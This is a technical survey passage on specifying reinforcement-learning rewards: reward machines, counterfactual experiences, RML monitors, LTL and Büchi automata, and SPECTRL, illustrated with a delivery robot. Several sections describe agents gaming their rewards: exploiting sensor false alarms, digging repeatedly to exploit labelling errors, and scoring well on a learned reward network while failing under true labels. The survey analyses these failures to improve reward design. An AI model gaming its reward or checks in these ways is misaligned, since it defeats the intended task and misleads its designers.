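Entering the wet corridor earns a large shaping bonus, as stepping into the lava did in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, and Toro Icarte and colleagues note the same oddity in their coffee task. Over a whole run from the parcel, the dry route returns 15.90 and the wet route 10, so shaping preserves the original gap of 5.90. The guarantee would still hold with v instead of −v, and the bonus would become a penalty. However, every uneventful step would then carry a penalty of 0.9 or 1, and a delivery would earn a net reward of zero.

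This potential also doesn't depend on where the robot is, so it can't indicate which way to walk. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds that information by using recorded data to estimate how close the agent is to making each event happen, then multiplying this estimate by the value of the machine state that would follow. In a simulated robotics task with drawers and boxes, agents with the new potential learned to lift a red box and hold it for about 1,538 steps on average. Agents whose potential depended only on the machine state scored 0, as did agents without shaping.

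### Learning about every machine state at once

The agent can run the machine itself, so after each move it can work out what would have happened in every other machine state. If the robot enters the depot without a parcel, the real experience is "looking, depot, reward 0". The agent can also add the experience "carrying, depot, reward 10", because the robot would have moved in the same way with a parcel. By the time it first finds a parcel, it may already have learned the way to the depot.

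Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. They prove that Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values, still converges to an optimal policy with these extra experiences. The added experiences have the right probabilities because the machine's state does not affect how the environment changes. The method needs an off-policy learner, which can learn from actions chosen by a different policy.

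They also tested a hierarchical method called HRM, which learns a separate skill for each transition in the machine. It often learns faster at first but can settle on a worse policy, because each skill is trained to finish its own part as soon as possible. In the coffee task, an agent using HRM goes to the nearest coffee machine even if using another one would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

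The experiments compared CRM with the same learning algorithms running on the product model without extra experiences:

| Environment | Runs | Result with CRM | Average running time without and with CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid, 4 tasks | 60 | Quickly learned optimal policies for all the tasks | 2.9 s, 32.1 s |
| Grid based on Minecraft, 10 tasks | 60 | Learned far faster than plain Q-learning | 1.3 min, 49.2 min |
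| Moving coloured balls, 10 tasks | 20 | Best final policies of all methods tested | 3.1 h, 23.4 h |
| Simulated running robot, laps between two points | 20 | 9 laps per episode on average | 7.7 h, 6.4 h |

In the lap task, HRM completed about 6 laps, while the plain learner was no better than random after 30 million steps. When the same robot only had to reach a distant point, the extra experiences rarely contained a reward, and HRM did best. On the Minecraft grid, the same number of steps took about 38 times as long with CRM, so CRM makes most sense when steps in the environment take a lot of time or money, or when plain learning rarely finds a reward.

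In Camacho and colleagues' experiments, with 30 runs per environment, automatic shaping sped up learning on both grids but did not help with the moving balls, the only environment that needed a neural network. In the later experiments, it made every method worse in the moving-balls environment when agents learned all ten tasks together.

### Tasks that need counting

Reward machines can express exactly those conditions on history that regular expressions can describe. This excludes some simple requirements, such as requiring a robot to drop off exactly as many parcels as it picked up, however many that is. A machine with k states cannot express this for every number. Among the k + 1 traces with 0, 1, 2, …, k picks, at least two, with i and j picks, must leave the machine in the same state. From then on, the machine gives both traces the same rewards for the same events, so it treats i drops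 as correct after j picks as well.

If the robot can carry at most ten parcels, a finite machine is enough, but it needs separate states for different counts. The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML), a language for writing runtime monitors, can store the count in a variable. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses RML to define reward machines.

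An RML specification has two parts. Event types describe which events matter, and a term describes the sequences in which they may occur. Adapting a formula from Donnelly and colleagues, the parcel task looks like this:

```
pick matches {event: 'pick'};
drop matches {event: 'drop'};

Main = A<1>;
A<n> = pick (A<n+1> \/ B<n-1>);
B<n> = if (n > 0) drop B<n-1> else drop;
```

The symbol `\/` means "or". After each pick, the robot may pick up another parcel or start dropping them, and `B<n>` requires n + 1 drops. When an event arrives, the monitor replaces the term with whatever remains to be done and reports one of four verdicts:

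- **True:** the trace satisfies the specification, and so will every continuation.
- **Currently true:** the trace satisfies it, but some continuation would not.
- **Currently false:** the trace does not satisfy it, but some continuation would.
- **False:** neither the trace nor any continuation can satisfy it.

For two picks followed by three drops, the monitor does the following:

| Event | What remains | Verdict |
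|---|---|---|
| `pick` | `A<2>` or `B<0>` | Currently false |
| `pick` | `A<3>` or `B<1>` | Currently false |
| `drop` | `B<0>` | Currently false |
| `drop` | Nothing | Currently true |
| `drop` | No valid continuation | False |

Event types can also contain variables. The type `move(x, y)` matches a move in any direction x over any distance y, and the term can then require a move of the same distance in the opposite direction. A reward machine would need a state for each combination of direction and distance.

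### Letting the agent see the monitor

RMLGym, a framework that Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues presented in 2023, gives the agent a reward for each verdict but does not show it the monitor's state, so the rewards can look random. After two picks and one drop, another drop completes the task, but after two picks and two drops, the same action in the same place violates the specification. An agent that sees only its position cannot predict which reward will follow, so it learns a blend of the two.

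Donnelly and colleagues pass the monitor's state, the remaining term, to the agent as part of its own state. This gives a product model like the one for an ordinary reward machine. They tested it on a small grid of letters, where the agent must visit the letters in a set order and any mistake ends the attempt. The rewards were 100 for success, −40 for failure, 10 for each change in the monitor's state, and 2 for each new combination of grid and monitor state.

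In one experiment, visiting the letter A produced a number N, and the agent then had to visit B once, C once and D N times. Agents using RML learned the task for every N from 1 to 10. Agents using counting reward automata, which are reward machines with added counters, failed for N above 3, but only because the team had built the automata to recognise numbers up to 3. For N up to 3, RML agents learned faster than counting automata with plain Q-learning and more slowly than counting automata with counterfactual experience, which the RML version lacks.

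Another experiment fixed N at 1 and compared agents that could see the monitor's state with RMLGym agents that could not. Over 1,000 episodes, the RMLGym agents did not learn the task reliably, while the agents that could see the state learned to succeed consistently. They did so even without the bonus for changing the state, so seeing it seems to explain the difference. With N fixed at 1, the task is to visit A, B, C and D in order, which a five-state reward machine could express. The experiment is therefore good evidence that seeing the monitor's state helps agents learn, but it does not test RML's extra expressive power.

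The bonus of 10 is not potential-based, and in a task with open-ended counting it could change the optimal policy. Suppose the delivery robot has an unlimited heap of parcels six steps from the depot. Each pick changes the monitor's state and so earns the bonus. With γ = 0.9, a robot that picks up parcels forever has a return of 100, even without the smaller bonus. Picking up one parcel and delivering it returns 10 + 0.9⁶ × 110, or about 68.5. With larger loads the return gets closer to 100 but never reaches it, so the optimal policy delivers nothing. The letter tasks don't have this problem because the agent reads N from a single event and cannot keep raising the count.

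An unbounded counter also gives both the monitor and the product model infinitely many states. The usual convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning therefore no longer applies. Donnelly and colleagues suggest feeding the count to a neural network as a number, which may help the network generalise but does not restore the guarantee.

### Stacks and arithmetic

Other extensions each add one kind of memory. Some add clocks, so that rewards can depend on elapsed time. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack, a list in which the machine can read and change only the top item. In their example, an agent finds treasure in a maze and must return by the same route. The machine puts each direction on the stack as the agent goes in, then removes them one at a time on the way back, checking that the agent moves in the opposite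 direction. The parcel-counting task also needs only a stack, with one item for each parcel on board.

The full stack makes the learning problem very large, because up to 10 moves in four directions can produce about 1.4 million different stacks. In the maze, the agent needs to see only the top item to know where to go next, which leaves five possibilities, including an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for when seeing the top k items is enough. If all situations that look the same to such an agent have the same value and the same best actions, hiding the rest of the stack loses nothing. The test requires solving the full problem first, with a limit on the size of the stack, so it is most useful on small versions of a task.

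Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, keep the finite machine but allow arithmetic and data in the events. A warehouse robot's event might be

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² and item = "H123" and weight < 10

In ordinary LTLf, a programmer has to write code that decides when this event occurs. Olivieri and colleagues instead use an SMT solver, a general-purpose program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic and other kinds of data. The full logic is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every question about its formulas, so they remove the operators that compare a variable's current value with its value at the next step. The restricted logic is decidable whenever the underlying arithmetic is. Software can then replace each condition with a simple symbol and translate the formula into an automaton in the usual way.

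Writing goals as formulas also helps with learning. Hindsight experience replay treats a failed run as a successful attempt to reach wherever the agent ended up. Olivieri and colleagues combined it with CRM and trained agents on four car-parking tasks, with 20 runs of each method. The combination was best or close to best on every task, and it was the only method that learned a successful policy on the hardest one.

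### When the labels are wrong

All these machines depend on the labelling function. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that it makes no mistakes, which they admit is unrealistic for many real problems. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, show that even a good sensor can produce many false detections. Their example is an office grid of 108 squares, two of which have coffee machines. The sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present. In 10,800 readings spread evenly over the grid, it detects coffee correctly 198 times and raises 106 false alarms, so only about 65% of its detections are right.

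A false alarm has lasting effects because the machine stays in its new state. If the delivery robot's parcel sensor gives a false alarm on 1% of steps, the machine has an even chance of being in the "carrying" state after 69 steps without a parcel. The robot can then enter the depot without a parcel and receive the reward of 10. Model checking the machine would not reveal the problem, because the machine correctly rewards a `depot` event that follows a `parcel` event.

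Training can make this worse because the agent benefits from finding places where the sensor fails. Suppose the parcel sensor gives false alarms 10% of the time on the square next to the depot and nowhere else. From that square, fetching a parcel along the dry route returns about 3.49, while waiting for a false alarm and then stepping into the depot returns about 4.74. The optimal policy therefore never fetches a parcel.

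*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) reports similar behaviour in a grid where agents dig for gold. Some agents exploited labelling errors by digging in the same square repeatedly. This raises the estimated chance of success if the software treats each dig as an independent chance of finding gold. With an estimated chance of 20% per dig, ten digs in an empty square would appear to have an 89% chance of success. Another method counted an event as real whenever its estimated probability passed a threshold. It worked well when all the errors were small, but failed whenever an error put an estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

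Parac and colleagues instead keep a probability for each machine state and also learn the machine itself from noisy labels. Their agents did about as well as agents with hand-written machines. The method assumes that the agent knows for certain whether an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, so noisy sensors can make it wrong about its progress but not about the final result. It also assumes that nothing besides a sensor's reading helps in judging whether an event occurred. A sensor that always fails in the same place, like the one next to the depot, breaks this assumption.

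If nobody can write a labelling function by hand, a neural network can learn one from examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on recordings with correct labels, used its labels to run reward machines during training, and then scored the agents with the correct labels. In a grid of coloured shapes, agents that had to visit a red, a blue and a green object in order while avoiding all triangles reached the maximum score of 1.00. A rival method used a network to predict each task's rewards directly. In the drawer environment, its agents earned high rewards from that network's predictions but almost nothing under the correct labels. Scoring against independent labels revealed this failure, and designers who write their labelling functions by hand can use the same test. Li and colleagues also show that a language model can draft a reward machine from an English description, but checking the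 reward machine alone would not be enough, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

Learning the labels from rewards alone is harder. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) give the agent a reward machine but not the meaning of its symbols, and train a network to find meanings that fit the rewards. Several meanings may fit equally well, and the wrong ones are known as reasoning shortcuts. In one of their tasks, the agent has to visit a pickaxe, a lava cell and a door in any order. A network that swapped the labels for the pickaxe and the door would still predict every reward correctly, so further training on that task could not correct it. The mistake would matter only if someone reused the labels for a task in which the order counts.

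## Rewards from linear temporal logic for tasks without an end

So far, the delivery robot's job has ended at the depot. A robot that keeps the depot supplied must instead keep returning there forever, without ever entering the wet corridor. Linear temporal logic (LTL) on infinite traces can state this requirement concisely, but turning it into rewards is much harder because no finite part of a run can show that the robot has met it.

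### Formulas about infinite traces

An LTL formula combines statements about single steps, such as `depot` or `wet`, using "not", "and", "or" and four temporal operators:

| Operator | Symbols | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| next p | X, ○ | p holds at the following step |
| p until q | U | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |
| eventually p | F, ◇ | p holds now or at some later step |
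| always p | G, □ | p holds now and at every later step |

"Next" and "until" are enough to define the other two: "eventually p" is "true until p", and "always p" is "not eventually not p". Designers can also nest the operators. "Always eventually `depot`" means that another visit still lies ahead at every step, so the robot visits the depot infinitely often. "Eventually always `depot`" means that at some point the robot enters the depot and never leaves. The supply robot's requirement is:

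always eventually `depot`, and always not `wet`

The finite-trace logic behind many reward machines uses the same operators as linear temporal logic but evaluates a run at its last step. An endless run has no last step, and no finite part of it can show whether a robot will keep visiting a location forever. The robot could stop after 1,000 visits or return after 1,000 steps away.

### Büchi automata

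A Büchi automaton reads an infinite trace and accepts it if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. The supply robot needs an automaton with three states, "visited", "waiting" and "trap", of which only "visited" is accepting. Before the first wet step, the automaton enters "visited" on every step at the depot and "waiting" on every other step. It stays in "trap" from the first wet step onward.

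This automaton is deterministic, meaning that each event leads to exactly one next state. Some formulas, such as "eventually always `depot`", have no deterministic Büchi automaton. If one existed for this formula, a long enough run of depot steps would always bring it to an accepting state, even after a step outside the depot. A trace could therefore alternate single steps outside the depot with runs of depot steps that each reach an accepting state. The automaton would accept this trace, although the trace leaves the depot infinitely often and so violates the formula.

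A nondeterministic automaton can handle the formula by guessing, at some step, that the robot will stay in the depot from then on. It then moves to a second part, where any step outside the depot leads to a trap. In the product model, this guess becomes an extra action for the agent. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) points out that guesses in a general nondeterministic automaton can require knowledge of the future, which no policy has.

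Limit-deterministic Büchi automata avoid this problem. They allow guesses only before the run enters the part that contains the accepting states, which is deterministic. The agent can therefore wait to guess until it reaches a place where it can stay. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that guesses too early cannot take the guess back during that episode, but can do better in the next one. Existing software translates any LTL formula into such an automaton. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses this type, and *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) uses Büchi automata that are "good for MDPs", a wider class with the same useful property.

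The main alternative is a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has pairs of "good" and "bad" sets. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the good set infinitely often and the bad set only finitely often. In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed choosing one pair and giving a positive reward for visiting its good set and a negative reward for visiting its bad set. Hahn and colleagues found a counterexample on a 2 × 2 grid. The agent may settle in either neighbour of its starting cell, but must never enter the cell diagonally opposite. The action "go" moves it to the neighbour in its row or the one in its column, with equal probability. Going once and then resting always succeeds. However, each Rabin pair rewards only one of the two resting places, so an agent trained on one pair keeps moving until it reaches that place, and succeeds only two thirds of the time.

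### Why counting visits fails

The obvious reward for a Büchi automaton is 1 for each visit to an accepting state, with an ordinary discount factor. Consider three policies for the supply robot:

| Policy | Accepting visits | Chance of meeting the requirement | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.99 | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Steps 0 to 4, then none | 0 | 4.10 | 4.90 | 0 |
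| B | Steps 9, 19, 29 and so on for ever | 1 | 0.59 | 9.55 | 0.1 |
| C | Every step with probability ½, otherwise none | 0.5 | 5.00 | 50.00 | 0.5 |

Only B is certain to meet the requirement. At γ = 0.9, A earns about seven times as much as B because it makes its visits early. B overtakes A when γ reaches about 0.981. If B made a visit every 100 steps instead of every 10, γ would have to reach about 0.998 for B to overtake A, so no single value is high enough for every environment.

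Raising γ doesn't make B score higher than C, because C earns more than B at both discounts and also has a higher average reward. The requirement is only that the robot never stops visiting the depot, however often it visits, but a reward for each visit favours frequent visits over reliable ones.

### Rewarding the chance of success

Hahn and colleagues replace the count with a probability. Whenever the product model takes an accepting transition, the run moves to a final state, called the sink, with probability 1 − ζ. The agent tries to maximise its probability of reaching the sink. The probability of having reached it after n accepting transitions is 1 − ζⁿ, so a run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1.

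At ζ = 0.99, A scores 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.049, while B scores 1 and C scores 0.5. These scores are close to the true probabilities. In general, the score is never below the true probability and is at most (1 − ζ)f above it, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into its long-term behaviour. For A, this limit is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05.

Because there are finitely many policies of the relevant kind, a gap separates the best satisfaction probability from the next best. Once ζ is high enough to make the error smaller than this gap, every policy that maximises the score is also optimal for the formula. If some policy meets the requirement with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works.

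The threshold matters when success is uncertain. Suppose a fault at the start stops B from making any visits 10% of the time, so B scores 0.9. At ζ = 0.5, A scores 0.969 and wrongly ranks above B. B ranks higher only when ζ exceeds about 0.631. This threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know.

This reward also arrives late. At ζ = 0.99, a run needs 100 accepting visits on average to reach the sink, which takes B about 1,000 steps. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) therefore rewards the agent along the way, using a "biased discount" that applies only at steps that earn a reward. If each accepting visit gives a reward of 1 − ζ and multiplies later rewards by ζ, then n visits give a total of 1 − ζⁿ, which equals the probability of having reached the sink. The agent gets feedback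 at its first visit, but the threshold stays the same.

Eventual discounting, a scheme from 2023, also discounts only positive rewards. Jothimurugan and colleagues say that it preserves optimal behaviour, but Le, Wagner and colleagues had already pointed out in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) that this generally holds only for a suitable discount factor. The example of A and the faulty B supports their point.

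### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues discount every step, but by different amounts. An accepting state pays 1 − γ_B and discounts later rewards by γ_B. Every other state pays nothing and discounts by γ, which is closer to 1. The scores below include their experimental setting, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999:

| Scheme | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99 | 0.049 | 0.096 | 0.5 |
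| γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 | 0.049 | 0.991 | 0.5 |

With equal discounts, the scheme is the same as counting visits, apart from a constant factor. When γ is much closer to 1 than γ_B, the nine steps between B's visits barely reduce its score. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that each policy's score approaches its satisfaction probability as γ tends to 1, provided that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. As with ζ, the optimal policy is also optimal for the formula once γ passes a threshold below 1 that depends on the environment. The value of γ in their experiments would be too low for a robot that took 1,000 steps between visits. The robot would score about 0.499, slightly less than C, despite being certain to succeed.

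They tested the method with Q-learning on two small grids where the robot slips sideways 20% of the time. On one grid, the shortest route to safety had a 20% chance of entering a forbidden cell, and the learned policy took a longer route that almost surely avoided it. The other task had no end, and required the robot to check on a baby repeatedly, return to its charger in between, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton for this formula had 47 states and the product model had 940. The robot learned a suitable route for each stage, such as taking the shortest path to the adult when the baby was awake.

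Several later papers set γ to exactly 1, which would remove the penalty for long gaps. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that this can mislead the learner. In their example, one action leads to an accepting state with a value of 1, and the other leads to a dead end that loops back to itself. The Bellman equation for the dead end becomes V = V, which is true of any number. If the learner's estimate for the dead end is 2, it prefers the dead end, and the equation does not correct the estimate. They prove that the correct solution is unique if γ is below 1, or if the learner fixes the value at 0 in every region that has no accepting state and that the policy cannot leave. In this example, a table of values that starts at zero gives the right answer, but a neural network's initial estimates are rarely exactly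 zero.

### No discounted reward works in every environment

All these schemes have a parameter whose safe value depends on the environment. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that redesigning the discounted reward cannot remove this dependence. Even for "eventually goal", no reward function and discount factor chosen in advance are faithful for all transition probabilities.

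Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small example, adapted here to the robot. The robot can jump from a ledge, which takes it straight to the depot half the time and breaks it otherwise. It can also walk to a jammed door, which opens with probability ε at each step. If it waits at the door, it is certain to get through eventually. But if the reward is 1 for every step at the depot, waiting gives the higher return only when ε exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Whatever γ the designer picks, jumping gives the higher return if ε is small enough.

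The full proof covers every possible reward function. Under a faithful reward, going straight to the goal must earn more than waiting for ever, by some margin. Because of discounting, waiting a very long time before reaching the goal earns almost the same as waiting for ever. It is therefore possible to build an environment where the wait is so long, and the direct route so nearly reliable, that the agent takes the direct route even though only waiting is certain to succeed. Alur and colleagues never assume that a reward machine has finitely many states, so the result also holds for rewards that depend on the whole history. A similar proof works for "always safe".

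### Average rewards

Averaging removes the preference for early rewards. For "eventually goal", a reward machine can pay 1 at every step after the agent reaches the goal. The long-run average is then 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, however long success takes. Alur and colleagues show that this translation is faithful in every environment, and that a similar one works for "always safe". They also prove that no machine that reads only the events can do the same for "infinitely often". If visits become rare enough, the average gets arbitrarily close to that of a run with hardly any visits.

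They left open whether a machine that also takes states and actions as input could succeed. Le and colleagues proved that it can, but only with memory. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that never visits and one that has already visited once can both wait in the same place forever. An ordinary reward function gives them the same long-run average reward, although only one has met the requirement.

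Their reward machine identifies regions of the product model where the agent can stay forever while satisfying the formula. In each region it selects one way of doing so, with a fixed action for each state. It gives a reward of 1 at every step while the agent follows these actions, and stops if the agent deviates. Policy B therefore receives a reward at every step of a chosen route instead of only at the depot. The average reward of each run is either 1 or 0, so the frequency of visits no longer matters, and the best achievable average equals the best probability of satisfying the formula. A policy that is nearly optimal for the reward is within the same margin of optimal for the formula.

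The choice of these regions depends on which transitions are possible. If the designer does not know this, the machine has to record every transition seen so far and revise the choice. This makes the machine exponentially large, since 20 possible transitions have about a million subsets. If the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, a machine as small as the automaton is enough.

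Le and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns an optimal policy in the limit. It solves a series of ordinary discounted problems, with γ = 1 − 1/k in round k, an allowed error of 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Once k is large enough, every successful round produces an optimal policy.

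In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) criticise this approach because it reveals little about when the optimal policies appear and has no implementation. Their own algorithm avoids rewards. In stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and it sets both the allowed error and the failure probability to 1/2ᵏ. If the smallest transition probability is 0.001 and the best policy beats the next best by 0.01, then from stage 10 on the assumption is correct and the allowed error is smaller than the gap between the policies. The chance of any failure from that stage on is at most about 0.2%. Le and colleagues' theorem also guarantees optimal policies from some round on, although the paper describes it as convergence in value only. The paper's advance is to relate the point where optimal policies appear to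 properties of the environment, but a user who does not know those properties still cannot tell when the algorithm has reached it.

### No bound on the number of samples

An algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if it is guaranteed to return a nearly optimal policy, with high probability, after a number of samples fixed in advance. This number may depend on the number of states and actions and on the allowed error and chance of failure, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but Alur and colleagues proved that none exists for the objective "always safe".

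Suppose the robot must stay dry forever and can park in one of two bays. One bay never floods and the other floods with probability x at each step, but the robot does not know which is which. Parking succeeds with probability 1 in the safe bay and 0 in the other, however small x is, because a flood will eventually come. If x is one in ten million, there is about a 90% chance of seeing no flood in a million steps in the unsafe bay. Without a flood, the data are the same whichever bay is safe, so the algorithm makes the same choice in both cases and is wrong in at least one. For any fixed number of samples, some x is small enough to cause this.

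Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, extended the result to every LTL formula that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps, by constructing two families of environments for each one. They also proved that all other formulas are PAC-learnable. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes the schemes of Hahn, Bozkurt and others as proxies that become correct only in an "unreachable limit" of their parameters. This is slightly too harsh, because in any finite environment a value below 1 is enough, although the learner cannot be sure that its value is high enough.

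### Ways around the limits

The simplest response is to set a deadline. If the robot has to stay dry for only 1,000 steps, a flood risk of one in ten million per step adds up to at most 0.0001, so either bay is nearly optimal. Jothimurugan and colleagues consider finite horizons sufficient for many practical tasks. But a deadline changes the requirement, since a policy that floods the depot on step 1,001 also passes.

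The engineer can also assume a lower bound on the transition probabilities. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then 10,000 dry steps in a bay are strong evidence that it never floods, because a bay that could flood would stay dry that long only about once in 22,000 attempts. Other researchers have obtained guarantees from knowing which transitions are possible, how quickly the environment settles into its long-run behaviour, or the likely length of runs. These assumptions are reasonable for a well-understood machine but hard to justify for a robot in an unfamiliar building.

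Discounted versions of LTL instead change the meaning of the formula so that early events count for more, which lets designers translate it directly into discounted rewards. The robot may still jump from the ledge, but only because a quick gamble scores higher than a long wait under the specification. The designer has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### What each formalism can express

LTL, discounted reward machines and long-run average rewards can each express a task that the other two cannot, as Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They compared 17 ways of specifying objectives, counting one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can.

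The supply robot example shows why a designer might want either LTL or rewards. A policy that visits the depot every 10 steps and one that visits every 20 both satisfy "always eventually `depot`" with probability 1, so the formula ranks them equally. A reward for each visit ranks the first policy higher, but it also ranks the unreliable policy C above B.

This comparison is consistent with Le and colleagues' translation from LTL to average rewards. The average rewards that Subramani and colleagues compared have no memory, and their test requires a formalism to express the whole ranking of policies, while a faithful translation has to preserve only the optimal ones. Subramani and colleagues chose the stricter test because training often stops short of the optimum, and a correct ranking is then more likely to give the agent useful guidance. They suspect that the most expressive of the 17 formalisms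 are too hard to optimise in general.

### Mungojerrie

Hahn and colleagues implemented the sink scheme in a tool called Mungojerrie. It reads an environment in the PRISM language and an automaton in the Hanoi Omega-Automata format, a standard format that LTL translators can produce. It then builds the product model with the sink and passes it to a learning algorithm. Mungojerrie also contains a probabilistic model checker, which has full access to the environment and can calculate how likely the learned policy is to satisfy the original formula.

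The 2018 experiments covered 21 small models, the largest with 122 states, and the model checker confirmed the probabilities that the learner found. Choosing an action with the highest value may not give a good policy. Suppose a model has one state and two actions, one accepting and one not. Both actions have a value of 1, because an agent that takes the non-accepting action can still switch later. But an agent that never switches fails. Mungojerrie therefore chooses at random among the actions with the highest value, so it takes the accepting action infinitely often.

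In one model, used to test the effect of ζ, the agent chose between two chains of states. Chain a had accepting transitions throughout but ended in a region with none, while chain b had none on the way but ended in an accepting region. Since b succeeds with certainty, any ζ below 1 should work in theory. In practice, if ζ is 0.5 and chain a has 20 accepting transitions, chain a scores 0.999999, which Q-learning can't reliably distinguish from 1. For low values of ζ, the learner rated both chains equally and mixed them, and the model checker found that the resulting policy satisfied the formula only half the time. As ζ approached 1, the learner began to choose b alone, and the probability of satisfying the formula jumped to 1. The estimate for chain a did not fall to its true value of 0 until ζ was 0.9999.

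## A language compiled into shaped rewards: SPECTRL

The limits on learning from linear temporal logic arise because runs never end, but many robot tasks have a natural time limit. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2020) presents SPECTRL, a language designed for such tasks. It leaves out parts of temporal logic so that a compiler can turn every formula into a shaped reward.

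### Four ways to build a task

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| achieve b | Reach a state where condition b holds |
| φ ensuring b | Complete task φ, with b true at every step |
| φ₁; φ₂ | Complete φ₁ and then φ₂ |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | Complete at least one of the two |

Designers can join conditions with "and" and "or" but not with "not", so "dry" has to be a condition in its own right. The delivery robot's task is:

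```
(achieve parcel; achieve depot) ensuring dry
```

The brackets matter because `achieve parcel; (achieve depot ensuring dry)` would let the robot use the wet corridor on its way to the parcel. In the 2020 paper, runs have a fixed length, and the robot must stay dry even after the delivery. In the 2025 tutorial by Jothimurugan and colleagues, an endless run succeeds as soon as its steps so far satisfy the formula, so the robot may get wet afterwards. The 2020 definition of "ensuring" skips the last state of a run, so a robot could finish in the wet corridor and still satisfy the formula. Jothimurugan's 2023 dissertation includes that state.

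SPECTRL cannot express endless tasks such as "always eventually `depot`". *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) gives a proof that SPECTRL can express every requirement that depends only on a fixed number of initial steps. This result seems to need a clock in the state. Under the definitions above, a run that satisfies a formula still satisfies it if the robot pauses for an extra step along the way, so no formula can require the robot to reach the depot on exactly the sixth step unless a condition can refer to the time.

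### A monitor with registers

The compiler needs a number that measures how well each basic condition holds and is positive exactly when the condition is true. For reaching a place, the 2020 paper uses 1 minus the distance to it, so the robot has to come within one metre if distances are in metres. For avoiding an area, it uses the distance to that area. Two conditions joined by "and" get the smaller of their two numbers, and two joined by "or" get the larger.

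The compiler then builds a task monitor, which is an automaton that can also store real numbers in registers. A slightly simplified monitor for the delivery robot has three states, "looking", "carrying" and "delivered", and three registers:

| Register | When the monitor updates it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | On moving from "looking" to "carrying" | 1 − distance to the parcel |
| x₂ | On moving from "carrying" to "delivered" | 1 − distance to the depot |
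| x₃ | At every step | Smallest distance from the wet floor so far |

If a run ends in "delivered", its reward is the smallest register value. If the robot comes within 0.2 metres of the parcel and 0.4 metres of the depot, and never gets closer than 0.5 metres to the wet floor, the registers hold 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so the reward is 0.5. If it enters the wet corridor, x₃ drops to 0 and so does the reward.

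The agent decides when the monitor changes state by taking an extra action, like the guess in a Büchi automaton. At 0.9 metres from the parcel, it could move the monitor to "carrying" immediately, but x₁ would then be 0.1 and the final reward could not exceed that. Waiting until it is closer allows a higher reward. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the formula exactly when some sequence of these choices gives it a positive reward. They also train a separate neural network for each monitor state, so the agent can behave differently before and after it has the parcel.

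### Ranking unfinished runs

A run that never reaches a final monitor state has a reward of minus infinity, which tells the learner nothing about how close it came. The compiler replaces this value with

best closeness + 2C(d − D) + L

"Best closeness" is the highest value that the condition for leaving the current monitor state has reached since the monitor entered that state. C is an upper bound on the size of this value. The depth d is the length of the longest path through the monitor to the current state, and D is the greatest depth. L is a number below every possible final reward. With C = 10, L = −1 and D = 2, the delivery robot's runs rank as follows:

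| Run | Final monitor state | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gets within 6 m of the parcel | Looking | −46 |
| Gets within 2 m of the parcel | Looking | −42 |
| Has the parcel, gets within 4 m of the depot | Carrying | −24 |
| Has the parcel, gets within 2 m of the depot | Carrying | −22 |
| Delivers through the wet corridor | Delivered | 0 |
| Delivers and stays 0.5 m from the wet floor | Delivered | 0.5 |

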